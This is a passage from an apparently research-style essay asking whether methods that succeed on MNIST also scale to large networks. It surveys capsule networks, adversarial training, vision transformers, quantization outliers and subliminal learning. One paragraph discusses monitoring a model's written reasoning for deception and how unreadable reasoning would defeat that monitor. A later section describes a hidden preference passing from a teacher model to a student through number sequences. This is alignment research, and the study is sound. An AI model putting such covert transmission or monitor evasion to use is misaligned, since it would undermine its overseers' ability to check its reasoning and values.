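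Later work supports the first interpretation in part. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019), Akrout and colleagues replaced the random return weights with learned ones and trained standard ImageNet networks about as well as backpropagation does. Hinton's *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) proposed a more radical alternative with no backward pass. The network processes each image twice, once with the correct label written into a corner and once with a wrong one. Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its activity is high for the correct pair and low for the wrong pair. To classify a new image, the program tries every label and picks the one that produces the most activity. The error was about 1.4% on MNIST, which matched backpropagation in a similar network. On CIFAR-10 it was 41% at best, compared with 37% for backpropagation. Hinton thought the algorithm was unlikely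 to replace backpropagation where electricity is not a constraint.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues used optical hardware to train transformers with over a billion parameters by direct feedback alignment, in one of the largest runs with any such rule. Those models are still about 10,000 times smaller than the lower of Nesov's guesses for the largest models of 2026. Although the rule can train transformers, it does not scale in the sense used here. Filipovich and colleagues trained language models of several sizes with it for *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation* (2022), and found no size at which the computing it might save would make up for the worse loss.

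### Adversarial training

An attacker who knows a network's weights can work out how to change each pixel slightly so that the network misreads the image, even though a person sees the same digit. An ordinary MNIST network with 99% accuracy can fall to 6.4% under a simple attack of this kind. Adversarial training is the most successful defence so far. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images, it minimises the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a set limit:

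minimise over the parameters: the average of max L(*x* + *δ*), where no entry of *δ* exceeds *ε*.

Here *x* is the image, *δ* the attacker's change to each pixel, L the loss and *ε* the limit on that change. The program can't find the true maximum, so it searches for a change that gives a high loss. It starts from a random small change, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims the change back to the limit, and repeats. It then trains the network on the changed image.

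*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) trained an MNIST network on adversarially altered images, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The network still read over 89% of the digits correctly under the paper's strongest attacks. On CIFAR-10, where pixels could change by only 8/255, or about 0.03, accuracy was 50% against a short search for damaging changes and about 46% against a longer one. The defence held up far better on MNIST, even though the attacker could change each pixel by almost ten times as much.

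The reason is that most pixels in an MNIST image are pure black or nearly pure white. If an attacker can change each value by at most 0.3, a black pixel ends up no brighter than 0.3 and a white one no darker than 0.7, so a network can recover the original almost perfectly by rounding every value at 0.5. Madry and colleagues found that the first layer of their trained network had learned something close to this. No such threshold exists for photographs, because they contain every shade between black and white.

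Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, found that the defended network did little better than an undefended one that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Attacks that change a few pixels by a lot, instead of all pixels by a little, still fooled it easily. They concluded that even MNIST was far from solved in this respect. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows that the dataset makes networks in general look robust. Networks of three designs withstood attacks better when trained on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, with a single exception after one design's first epoch.

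Capsule networks disappeared, but adversarial training became the standard defence, and researchers have spent years improving it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on 98 of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models, published between 2018 and 2024. One copy of the leaderboard's results, Codesota's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, lists 71.07% accuracy under attack for a network from 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024. Progress from 46% to 74% took seven years, much larger networks and large amounts of artificially generated training data. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), the benefit of scale on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original subject and fool people as well.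 That ceiling is about the same as the first MNIST result. The paper also cites work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

### Capsule networks

Each hidden unit in an ordinary network outputs one number, whereas a capsule outputs a vector, a list of numbers meant to describe one object or part of an object. The vector's length represents the probability that the object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, slant and thickness. Turning a digit should then change the vector's direction but not its length. Researchers hoped that a network of capsules would break an image down into a tree of parts and wholes, as people seem to do, and would recognise objects from angles not seen in training.

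Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, connected the layers with a procedure called routing by agreement, which works as follows:

1. Each lower capsule multiplies its vector by a separate grid of learned weights for each higher capsule. The result is a prediction of that higher capsule's vector.
2. At first every lower capsule divides its influence equally among the higher ones.
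3. Each higher capsule adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by influence, and shrinks the total to a length between 0 and 1.
4. Each lower capsule shifts influence towards the higher capsules whose vectors agree with its predictions. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, usually for three rounds in all.

If a stroke and a loop both predict a 6 in the same place and at the same slant, they reinforce each other and the network classifies the digit as a 6.

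The capsule network averaged 0.25% error on MNIST over three runs, compared with 0.39% for the convolutional baseline, and had 8.2 million parameters to the baseline's 35.4 million. But the capsule network also had a second training objective that the baseline lacked, to redraw the digit from its capsule. Going from one round of routing to three changed the error from 0.34% to 0.35% without that objective, and from 0.29% to 0.25% with it. In the first round every capsule spreads its influence evenly, so only the later rounds route by agreement. The MNIST evidence for routing by agreement is therefore a reduction of about four errors per 10,000 digits, seen only with the second objective.

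Sabour and colleagues tested their capsule network on pairs of heavily overlapping digits, where its error was 5.2% and the baseline's was 8.1%. They also trained capsule and convolutional networks on shifted digits and tested them on slanted, stretched and rotated ones. The capsule network got 79% right and the convolutional network 66%, although both had scored 99.2% on digits that were only shifted. Both tests used MNIST digits on black backgrounds. On CIFAR-10, seven capsule networks combined had an error of 10.6%, which Sabour and colleagues describe as about what convolutional networks first achieved on that dataset. They suggest that a capsule network tends to account for everything in the image, and that the backgrounds of photographs vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model. They fairly described their results as an early indication that capsules were worth exploring.

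Many groups explored capsule networks, but none got them to work well on large photographs. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) report in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* that the best capsule variant reached 60.07% accuracy on ImageNet, at a time when the best convolutional networks and transformers were at 90% or above. To look for the cause, they trained 121 capsule networks of different shapes on digits and on CIFAR-10.

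The tree of parts didn't form. If it had, a capsule would send its output to different places depending on the image. In a network with several layers of 16 capsules, the typical capsule in the second or third layer effectively had fewer than two destinations, so its route was almost fixed. The vectors' lengths also changed when the researchers turned or stretched the digit, which contradicts the idea that length represents only whether an object is present.

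Many capsules also stopped working during training. The update to a capsule's weights is proportional to the capsule's own activity, and the signal that could raise its activity is proportional to those weights, so once both are near zero, neither can recover. In the fourth layer of one design, 63% of the capsules had stopped working, and in other experiments the figure reached 84%. Deeper networks lost more capsules. Networks that always spread influence evenly instead of routing by agreement classified images more accurately because all their capsules stayed in use.

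The number of weights needed for routing also grows quickly, because every pair of capsules in neighbouring layers needs its own weight matrix. If two neighbouring layers have 1,000 capsules each and every capsule holds 16 numbers, connecting them takes a million matrices of 256 weights each, or 256 million weights.

MNIST results revealed none of these problems. The original network had a single routing layer that led straight to the ten digit capsules, so it had no middle layers in which capsules could die. The training loss acts directly on those ten capsules, which keeps them alive. The images were also small enough to keep the computation manageable, and their backgrounds were black. Even the deeper networks that Mitterreiter and colleagues built classified 99.2% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly while most of the capsules in one layer were dead, so a researcher could not have detected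 the fault from the accuracy score.

### The ideas that nobody lists

A reader who saw only the MNIST results would have had trouble telling the successes from the failures. Dropout cut errors by 31% compared with the best earlier network of the same kind. Capsule networks cut errors by 36% compared with their baseline, and Adam tied with its main rival in the first experiment. Reputation would not have helped, because Hinton co-wrote both the dropout and capsule papers.

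The harder tests were more informative. Dropout beat the best published results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in its first paper. Adam did about as well as the best competing optimizer for each task on film reviews and photographs. Capsule networks were years behind on CIFAR-10 in their first paper, and adversarial training lost almost half its robust accuracy when Madry and colleagues moved from digits to photographs. The methods that lasted therefore had evidence beyond MNIST from the start. Researchers who took up dropout in 2012 could look at its large gain on ImageNet, and the 50 digits on MNIST probably added little to that evidence.

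Researchers in those years tried almost everything on MNIST, because it was the customary first experiment. Methods from that period are therefore likely to have an MNIST result whether they later became famous or came to nothing. The lists that Cloud and Greydanus give are good evidence that methods which scale usually pass on MNIST, but they don't show how often methods that don't scale also pass, which is needed to calculate the likelihood ratio. If five methods passed and became standard while 50 others passed and did not, a pass meant a 9% chance of becoming standard. If 500 others did not, the chance was about 1%.

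Neither figure is known. Capsules provide a small part of the missing count. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite over a dozen later modifications of the original design, with new routing procedures, different kinds of capsule or parts borrowed from convolutional networks. None of them made capsules competitive on ImageNet. These modifications were published, but a full count would also have to include methods that were not. Someone would have to find out what happened to every method that a group tried on MNIST in a given year, including those that its inventors dropped the following week.

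## Must a method that works in large networks also work on MNIST?

Cloud's routine drops any idea that fails on MNIST or has no application to it. That is safe only if every method that works in large networks also works in small ones. The list of famous methods that began on MNIST doesn't show whether this is true. Researchers rarely pursue an idea after it fails its first test, so if a method failed on MNIST but would have helped a frontier system, probably nobody found out.

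"Works on MNIST" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the method's effect appears in a digit classifier, or that the method beats a well-tuned baseline there. The requirement is much easier to defend in the first sense.

### The argument for requiring it

Adam's update rule uses only the gradient and its square. It doesn't depend on the data being text or on the size of the network, and every network that learns by backpropagation has gradients. If Adam had been unable to train a digit classifier at all, Kingma and Ba would have had good reason to doubt their account of why it works, including in larger networks. Similarly, if a method rests on a general fact about neural networks, that fact should hold in a small network, where checking it takes seconds.

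Requiring success on MNIST also guards against ideas that depend on incidental features of current language models. Many current models write out their reasoning in English before they answer, and a safety method might monitor that reasoning for signs of deception. If later models reasoned in internal numbers that nobody could read, the monitor would be useless. Cloud compares the requirement to regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting quirks of its training data. The requirement similarly discourages researchers from fitting their methods to quirks of today's models.

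A researcher who applied the requirement strictly would also reject the monitor, because a digit classifier writes no reasoning to check. Yet the monitor could prevent harm for as long as models reason in English.

### Why Cloud calls the assumption false

Cloud's main objection to his own premise is that an effective learner exploits patterns specific to its subject. He attributes language models' success to their use of the sparseness, discreteness, scale and diversity of natural language. A method that takes advantage of the rarity of most words has no such pattern to exploit in MNIST, where the inputs are grids of grey pixels and the ten labels occur about equally often.

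His other objection is that some properties appear only at scale. He regards AI systems that do AI research as a central source of catastrophic risk, and nobody can study that process in a system that can't do research. He gives introspection as another example. Language models also accept instructions in plain words, which allows interventions that have no equivalent in other networks. Researchers also learn a good deal by talking to them.

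How much these objections matter depends on what future AI looks like. *Omniscaling to MNIST* concedes that requiring methods to work on MNIST is less useful if powerful AI comes from scaling up language models, because today's models would then be good evidence about future ones. Frontier systems in 2026 are still built on language models, so by Cloud's reasoning the requirement is less useful now than it would be if a different design had replaced them.

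### Vision transformers: losing small, winning large?

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the transformer to photographs by cutting each image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and treating each patch as a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image became 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. The resulting vision transformer has to learn from data which patches are neighbours, whereas a convolutional network has this information built in, which helps most when data is scarce.

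Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of a Google collection of 303 million photographs. With 9 million photographs, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network of similar speed, but with 90 million or more it did better. After training on the full collection and then briefly on ImageNet, the transformer classified 80.7% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly and the convolutional network 77.5%, with about the same computation. Averaged over five datasets, transformers needed a quarter to half as much computation as convolutional networks to reach the same accuracy.

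The larger of two transformers also did better only when both were trained on more data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, a model with 307 million parameters scored 76.5% and one with 86 million scored 77.9%. With 303 million photographs, the larger model scored 87.1% and the smaller one 84.2%.

The transformer lost even when trained on 9 million photographs, 150 times as many images as MNIST has for training. On MNIST, it would probably have lost by only a small margin. *Understanding Why ViT Trains Badly on Small Datasets* (2023) compares a vision transformer with a standard convolutional network, both trained from scratch. The transformer scored 81.4% on CIFAR-10 against the convolutional network's 92.8%, but on a set of colour images of digits the scores were 95.2% and 95.8%. The paper attributes this to the simplicity of the digit dataset.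 In *Vision Conformer* (2023), a plain vision transformer scored under 99% on MNIST, averaged over five runs, while a version with added convolutions reached 99.03%. A researcher testing transformers on MNIST would have kept the idea if they only had to read digits, but dropped it if they had to beat a good convolutional network.

Later work has weakened this example at both large and small scale. At large scale, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, pointed out that many comparisons had used old and weak convolutional networks. They trained a newer family on about 4 billion labelled images and reached 90.3% on ImageNet using about 110,000 processor-core hours. By their estimate, two strong vision transformers would need 120,000 and 130,000 hours on the same processors to reach 90.2% and 90.3%. Smith and colleagues had optimised their networks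 for those processors, and the networks run less well on others. They concluded that there is no strong evidence that vision transformers win a fair comparison. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had already shown a modernised convolutional network competing with leading transformers. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) still repeats the older view that transformers commonly win when data is plentiful.

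The transformer's weakness at small scale depends partly on how researchers train it. *Pre-training of Lightweight Vision Transformers on Small Datasets with Minimally Scaled Images* (2024) reports that small vision transformers reached 96.41% on CIFAR-10 after pre-training on small datasets.

So a method can do clearly worse than another on millions of images and at least match it on hundreds of millions. This refutes the rule that good methods must win at small scale. It is less clear whether dropping vision transformers would have been a serious mistake. If Smith and colleagues are right, image classification would have lost little accuracy. The loss would have been mainly practical, since a transformer can use similar components for images and text.

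### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers often express an improvement in training as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to reach a given loss. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

To find out where that gain came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with ablations, changing one component of a small transformer at a time, such as the activation function or the optimizer, and measuring how much more or less computation the network needed to reach the same loss. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch to transformers from the LSTM (an older recurrent network), improved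 it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and a design called mixture-of-experts raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million and 29 million respectively. The transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy target loss and 29 at a harder one. A gain grows like this whenever two methods improve at different rates. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove is *a*·C^(−α) for the LSTM and *b*·C^(−β) for the transformer, where C is the computation used. The transformer's gain over an LSTM trained with computation C is then

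gain = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. With made-up values of 0.07 for α and 0.09 for β, a million times as much computation multiplies the gain by about 22.

Extending their fitted curves to the computation of a large 2023 training run, Gundlach and colleagues put the switch from LSTMs to early transformers at a factor of 352. A better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data contributed another 3.7, and all the changes whose value does not depend on scale contributed 2.6. The total is about 3,360, within a factor of 6.5 of the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Because gains multiply, their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

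log(352 × 3.7)/log(3,360) ≈ 0.88.

By this measure, 88% of the reconstructed gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale. A small experiment would still detect some of the gain. At 10¹⁶ operations, about 27,000 times what the digit network needs, the total gain is about 20. That is 37% of the 2023 gain by the same measure, so an experiment of that size misses about 63%.

These figures are extrapolated a long way from small models. Ho and colleagues, who fitted formulas to historical models instead of training new ones, found that changes in the exponents contributed almost nothing. Better tuning of the LSTMs could also narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

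The transformer is a weaker counterexample to necessity than the factor of 352 suggests, because it already beat the LSTM in the small experiments. A researcher would have kept it and underestimated it. The balance between parameters and data is a closer fit. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that developers spend extra computation mostly on more parameters, and Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that data should grow equally fast. Within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the two recommendations perform about equally well, and they separate only in larger runs. A small comparison would have reported no benefit. (The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers had actually followed the earlier advice, which is uncertain for many models.)

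The commenter who said MNIST would discard lots of good ideas may therefore have overestimated how many, but it could still discard important ones. When Gundlach and colleagues replaced four modern components of the transformer with older ones, its loss still fell with added computation at nearly the same rate. Small language-model experiments seem to give about the right results for most ordinary refinements. They are least reliable for the rare changes that matter most, and Gundlach and colleagues warn that some methods might even do harm at small scale and help at large scale, though they don't demonstrate an example.

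### A fault that small models don't have

Some methods solve a problem that arises only in large networks. The clearest case concerns quantization, which saves memory by storing a network's numbers less precisely. A simple version divides a list of numbers by the largest one, ignoring signs, multiplies by 127 and rounds to the nearest whole number, so that each fits in 8 bits. A single extreme value can make most of the others round to zero. If the largest number is 1, 0.2 becomes 25, which converts back to 0.197. But if the list also contains a 60, 0.2 scales to 0.2 × 127/60 = 0.42, which rounds to zero.

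In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that large language models contain such values, which they call outlier features. Their method keeps the few affected dimensions at 16 bits and rounds everything else to 8. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the middle row shows the best of their ordinary 8-bit methods.

| | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion |
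|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Ordinary 8-bit rounding | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| 8-bit rounding, outliers kept at 16 bits | 25.69 | 15.92 | 14.43 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

In models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, ordinary rounding loses almost no performance, so treating outliers specially has no useful benefit. At 13 billion, ordinary rounding makes the model slightly worse than a rounded model half its size, while the special treatment restores full performance. Cruder kinds of rounding did damage even at 125 million parameters. A researcher who required the special treatment to improve a small model would have rejected it, even though large models needed it.

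As models grew from 6 to 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers rose from 65% to 100%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 outliers in a 2,048-token passage, all in six dimensions. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with 0.1% for the same number of random dimensions.

When Dettmers and colleagues plot outliers against perplexity instead of size, the curve is smooth, so measurements on smaller language models might have given some warning of the jump. Scale is also not the only cause. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model that lost only about a quarter of a percent of its performance to 8-bit rounding. They achieved this through their choice of training settings, including stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights during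 training. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024), a change of architecture kept outliers low at 7 billion parameters without worsening the loss. Outliers are still a problem, however, and *S2D* (2026) reports that they also grow with the scale and length of training in vision models.

Engineers can thus prevent the fault, but experiments on small models did little to show them how. Ahmadian and colleagues first compared training settings in models with 410 million parameters. Rounding did very little damage under any of the settings, so they had to move to models with 6 billion parameters. Even the 410-million-parameter models were about 4,000 times the size of the digit network.

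### Understanding an instruction

Safety research has similar problems. Some proposals rely on a model understanding what its developers want it to value. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models avoid harmful answers when told to. The ability appeared at 22 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues think a model needs to be able to follow instructions and to have learned concepts such as stereotyping and discrimination.

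The size threshold for moral self-correction may not be fixed. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) argues that smaller models are capable of it, and *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) disputes that the behaviour reflects moral sensitivity at all. Neither argument makes MNIST more useful here, because a digit classifier can't receive instructions and nothing in its training data concerns harm. A researcher could train it to prefer some labels over others and call those preferences its values, but the result would have very little bearing on a model that has a concept of honesty and may or may not behave honestly.

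### The research programme that Cloud dropped

In 2022 Cloud learned about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does by reverse-engineering its calculations from the ground up. He asked whether the idea applied to MNIST and decided that it didn't. He reasoned that a small network's calculations might classify digits accurately without containing any algorithm that a person would find satisfying to read. He thought the same argument applied to language models, so he never pursued mechanistic interpretability.

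Cloud's "no" was a prediction that an experiment would turn up nothing worthwhile. He gives an argument for it here but describes no experiment. One was possible, since anyone can train a digit classifier and examine its weights, and *Omniscaling to MNIST* itself lists interpretability among the safety topics researchers could study on MNIST.

If the prediction is right, a network can be accurate without being interpretable, so we can't assume that a language model contains readable algorithms. But it still might. A network can read a digit by adding up weak evidence from hundreds of pixels, with no meaningful intermediate step. Text contains rules, such as closing a bracket that was opened earlier, which a network might follow by a procedure that a person could describe. Whether a network contains readable algorithms may well depend on whether they help with its task. Cloud rejects the omniscaling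 assumption because language models exploit structure that digits lack, which is also a reason to doubt that findings about readable algorithms in MNIST networks apply to language models.

His conclusion could still be correct, since a frontier system might be too complicated for anyone to reverse-engineer usefully, but the evidence for that would have to come from language models. His decision to work on something else is easier to defend than his inference. A researcher can work on only a few ideas, so a plausible doubt about one is a good enough reason to choose another, though not a good enough reason for other people to stop working on it.

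### When a failure should count

Cloud's routine rejects an idea that has no MNIST version as firmly as one that failed on MNIST, but only the failure is a test result. A method for detecting lies in written answers, for example, has no natural MNIST version whether or not it works, so the lack of one has a likelihood ratio of 1. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a failed test lowers the chance that a method scales from 5% to 1.3%, while having no test leaves it at 5%. The lack of an MNIST version can still be a warning if the method depends on something that later systems may not have, such as reasoning in readable English.

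A failure on MNIST should count heavily against a method if the explanation of how the method works predicts success there. Gradient routing is supposed to make parts of a network specialise, and the explanation of how it does this doesn't depend on language or a large network. If the first experiment had produced a digit classifier with no specialisation, and Cloud had ruled out a bug, he would have had strong reason to doubt that the method would work in a language model. He would have had even stronger reason if specialisation had failed to appear across several network sizes and settings.

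A failure on MNIST should count for little if the explanation of why the method works predicts no benefit at that scale. Vision transformers lack the built-in assumptions about images that convolutional networks have, and they need a great deal of data to make up for it, so they should be expected to lose to a convolutional network when trained on 60,000 digits. A quantization method that keeps outliers at 16 bits can't help a network that has no outliers. A tie with a baseline that misclassifies only 25 digits is also weak evidence against a method.

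Researchers can usually tell which case they are in by writing down, before the run, what result they expect on MNIST if their explanation is right. If they expect no difference, they should skip MNIST and start with the smallest network in which they do expect one. For the 8-bit problem, that network was a language model with billions of parameters.

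## Do explanations carry over better than performance results?

Writing down a prediction before an MNIST run shifts attention from whether a method wins to why it should. In *Which research results will generalize?*, the machine-learning researcher Roger Grosse (2014) argues that only knowledge of the second kind, about why a method should work, carries over well to new settings. A finding that "algorithm A works better than algorithm B" probably won't hold in a new setting, because which algorithm wins can depend on the dataset's size, complexity and labelling errors, and on the computers available. Netflix, for example, never used the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize.

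Grosse expects knowledge of trade-offs to last longer. Dropout reduces overfitting but makes the gradients noisier. Optimizers that use the curvature of the loss take better steps than stochastic gradient descent, but each step requires far more computation. Someone who understands these trade-offs can ask how a new problem differs from familiar ones and adjust the method accordingly.

Grosse defends toy problems because researchers have to vary one factor at a time and run the program many times to learn about a trade-off. On the hardest benchmarks, researchers often compare their final score with a published score from a different system. Grosse and a colleague once replaced one component of an object-detection program with another that solved the same mathematical problem, and performance collapsed. Because the models took so long to run, the two researchers needed a week to discover that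 the components used different stopping rules.

### How the argument has held up

The history of dropout supports Grosse's view. He wrote in 2014 that with larger datasets, overfitting may matter less and computing time more, and developers of large language models later stopped using dropout for much the same reason. Dropout's MNIST score gave no reason to expect this, but the trade-off between reducing overfitting and saving computing time did. Vision transformers also fit his view, because they performed worse than convolutional networks until they had enough data to make up for their lack of built-in assumptions. However, researchers couldn't work out from the trade-off alone how much data was enough, and had to find out by experiment.

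Grosse's claim about rankings now looks too strong. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer already beat the LSTM at small scale. Rankings can hold up well when only the size changes and the data and task stay the same. Grosse joked that if rankings generalised, there would be one algorithm for everything. Transformers trained with Adam or a similar optimiser now handle text and do well on images, which is closer to a single algorithm than he expected.

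Explanations can also fail. The appealing explanation of capsule networks was that they assemble parts into wholes in a tree, but Mitterreiter and colleagues found that this tree never formed. Kaplan and colleagues described a trade-off between parameters and data, and their advice on balancing the two misled developers about larger runs. An explanation deserves more trust if someone has changed the proposed cause and seen the predicted result. Two AI safety projects ran such tests on MNIST.

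### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect in language models that they called subliminal learning. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then finetuned (further trained) a copy of the same model, the student, on those numbers. The student came to prefer owls, although the finetuning data never mentioned them.

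According to *Omniscaling to MNIST*, the team worried that they were fooling themselves, and wanted to know whether the effect was a quirk of language models or of their training setup. They built an MNIST version in which the student acquired a bias towards predicting 0, and later one in which it learned to read all ten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the later version 100 times, as follows:

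1. They created a network with random parameters, two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits. The other three, the auxiliary outputs, stand for nothing.
2. They trained the teacher on 50,000 digits for five epochs, with a loss that used only the ten digit outputs. The auxiliary outputs changed anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
3. They started the student from the teacher's original random parameters. They showed it 60,000 images of random noise and trained it to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. The student saw no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.
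4. They tested the student's digit outputs on the MNIST test set.

The 100 students read 55.3% of the digits correctly on average, where guessing would get about 10%. Their scores ranged from 26.3% to 76.0%. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much the shared start matters in a network with one hidden layer. Their student scored 75.2% when it started from the teacher's original parameters and 9.5% when it started from different ones.

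The student's digit outputs work even though the weights that produce them are never trained and keep their random starting values. The teacher's digit weights began at those same values, and training adapted its hidden layers to them. As the student's hidden layers move in a similar direction, its untrained digit weights begin to give sensible answers. Li and colleagues checked this by training only the hidden layer, which gave 73.1% accuracy. Training only the auxiliary output weights gave 8.4%, the same as no training.

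### Why the start matters

Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised case in which the teacher and the student each take one small training step. Let *g* be the gradient of the teacher's loss at the shared start, so the teacher moves by −*εg*. Let *J* be a table of how much each auxiliary output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's auxiliary outputs then change by about −*εJg*. A student that takes a gradient step to copy this change, with learning rate *η*, moves by −*ηεJ*ᵀ*Jg*. The teacher's loss, measured on the student, changes by about

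*g* · (−*ηεJ*ᵀ*Jg*) = −*ηε*‖*Jg*‖²,

which is never positive. The student therefore gets better at the teacher's task or stays the same, whatever inputs it trains on.

For example, a network might have two parameters and one auxiliary output, with loss gradient *g* = (1, 3) and auxiliary-output gradient *J* = (2, −1). The teacher moves by −*ε*(1, 3), which raises its auxiliary output by *ε*. The student copies the rise by moving by *ηε*(2, −1). Its first parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the loss still falls by *ηε* because the second parameter affects it more. If the student had started from different parameters than the teacher, the difference between their auxiliary outputs would mostly reflect their different starting points, and copying the teacher's output would teach the student nothing about digits.

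The theorem doesn't cover real training, which takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's gradient pointed at least slightly towards better digit reading on 78% of steps. The average cosine was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When they removed the helpful part of the gradient wherever it appeared, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. The student therefore learned to read digits from this small agreement. This is the kind of controlled experiment that Grosse had in mind, and it takes little compute on MNIST.

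### Is the cause the same in language models?

The need for teacher and student to start from the same weights does carry over. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that favored cats as the teacher. A student copy of the same model named cats in 67.7% of its answers, up from 2.0%. Four students of other sizes from the same family each gained at most 0.7 percentage points.

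Blank and colleagues trace most of the effect to a steering vector, a fixed list of values that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. The prompt about cats has roughly the effect of adding such a vector to the teacher's activations, and training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

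They then tested for the same cause on MNIST by training only the student's biases, the nearest equivalent to adding a fixed vector. Accuracy stayed near 10%, so they limited their explanation to language models. The comparison is a little unfair because it compares a preference with a skill. Adding the same numbers for every image can make a network favour one answer, but it is a poor way to teach it to tell ten digits apart. The team's earlier experiment, with a bias towards 0, would be a closer match for a preference for cats.

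Other differences are harder to explain away. Most experiments on open-weight models, which anyone can download, use LoRA, a technique that freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. A setting called the rank determines the addition's size. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect grows and then shrinks as the rank increases, and disappears when training changes all the weights. The effect also depends on the prompt. One student, which trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

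| | Digit classifier | Open-weight language models |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a shared start | Yes | Yes |
| Occurs when training changes every weight | Yes | No, according to Blank and colleagues and Nief and colleagues |
| Occurs with plain gradient descent | Yes, even after one step | No, according to Blank and colleagues, though other researchers report that it can |
| Liminal training prevents it | No: accuracy falls only from 55% to 49% | Yes, in small models, according to its inventors |

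(Liminal training penalises the student for moving away from the original model's outputs, most heavily early in training.)

The MNIST experiment doesn't use LoRA, so a LoRA artifact can't explain its result. Such an artifact might not explain the original results with GPT-4 models either, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its finetuning service works.

The theorem applies to language models as well as digit classifiers, but it doesn't settle the question. It guarantees only that the teacher's loss won't rise, so any improvement could be too small to notice. It also assumes that a training step produced the teacher, but in most of the open-weight experiments, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt.

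Li and colleagues think one mathematical account covers both MNIST and language models. On MNIST, the student learns better from random noise than from real digits, which they attribute to noise activating more of the hidden layer. They found a similar pattern in Qwen. Students named cats in 90.8% of answers when the teacher's prompts were random numbers, 63.1% when they were gibberish and 34.3% when they were medical questions. This order fits their account, but it is a weaker test than following the gradients, which they did on MNIST. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a different explanation of why the shared start matters. It treats the teacher as nearly a random network when generating the data, so only a student with very similar internal structure can recover the preference from the patterns in the data.

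This is a mixed result for Grosse's argument. The effect occurs in both settings and requires a shared starting point in both. But the explanation that Kitkana and Arora confirmed on MNIST may not be the main one for language models.

### Forgetting that only looks complete

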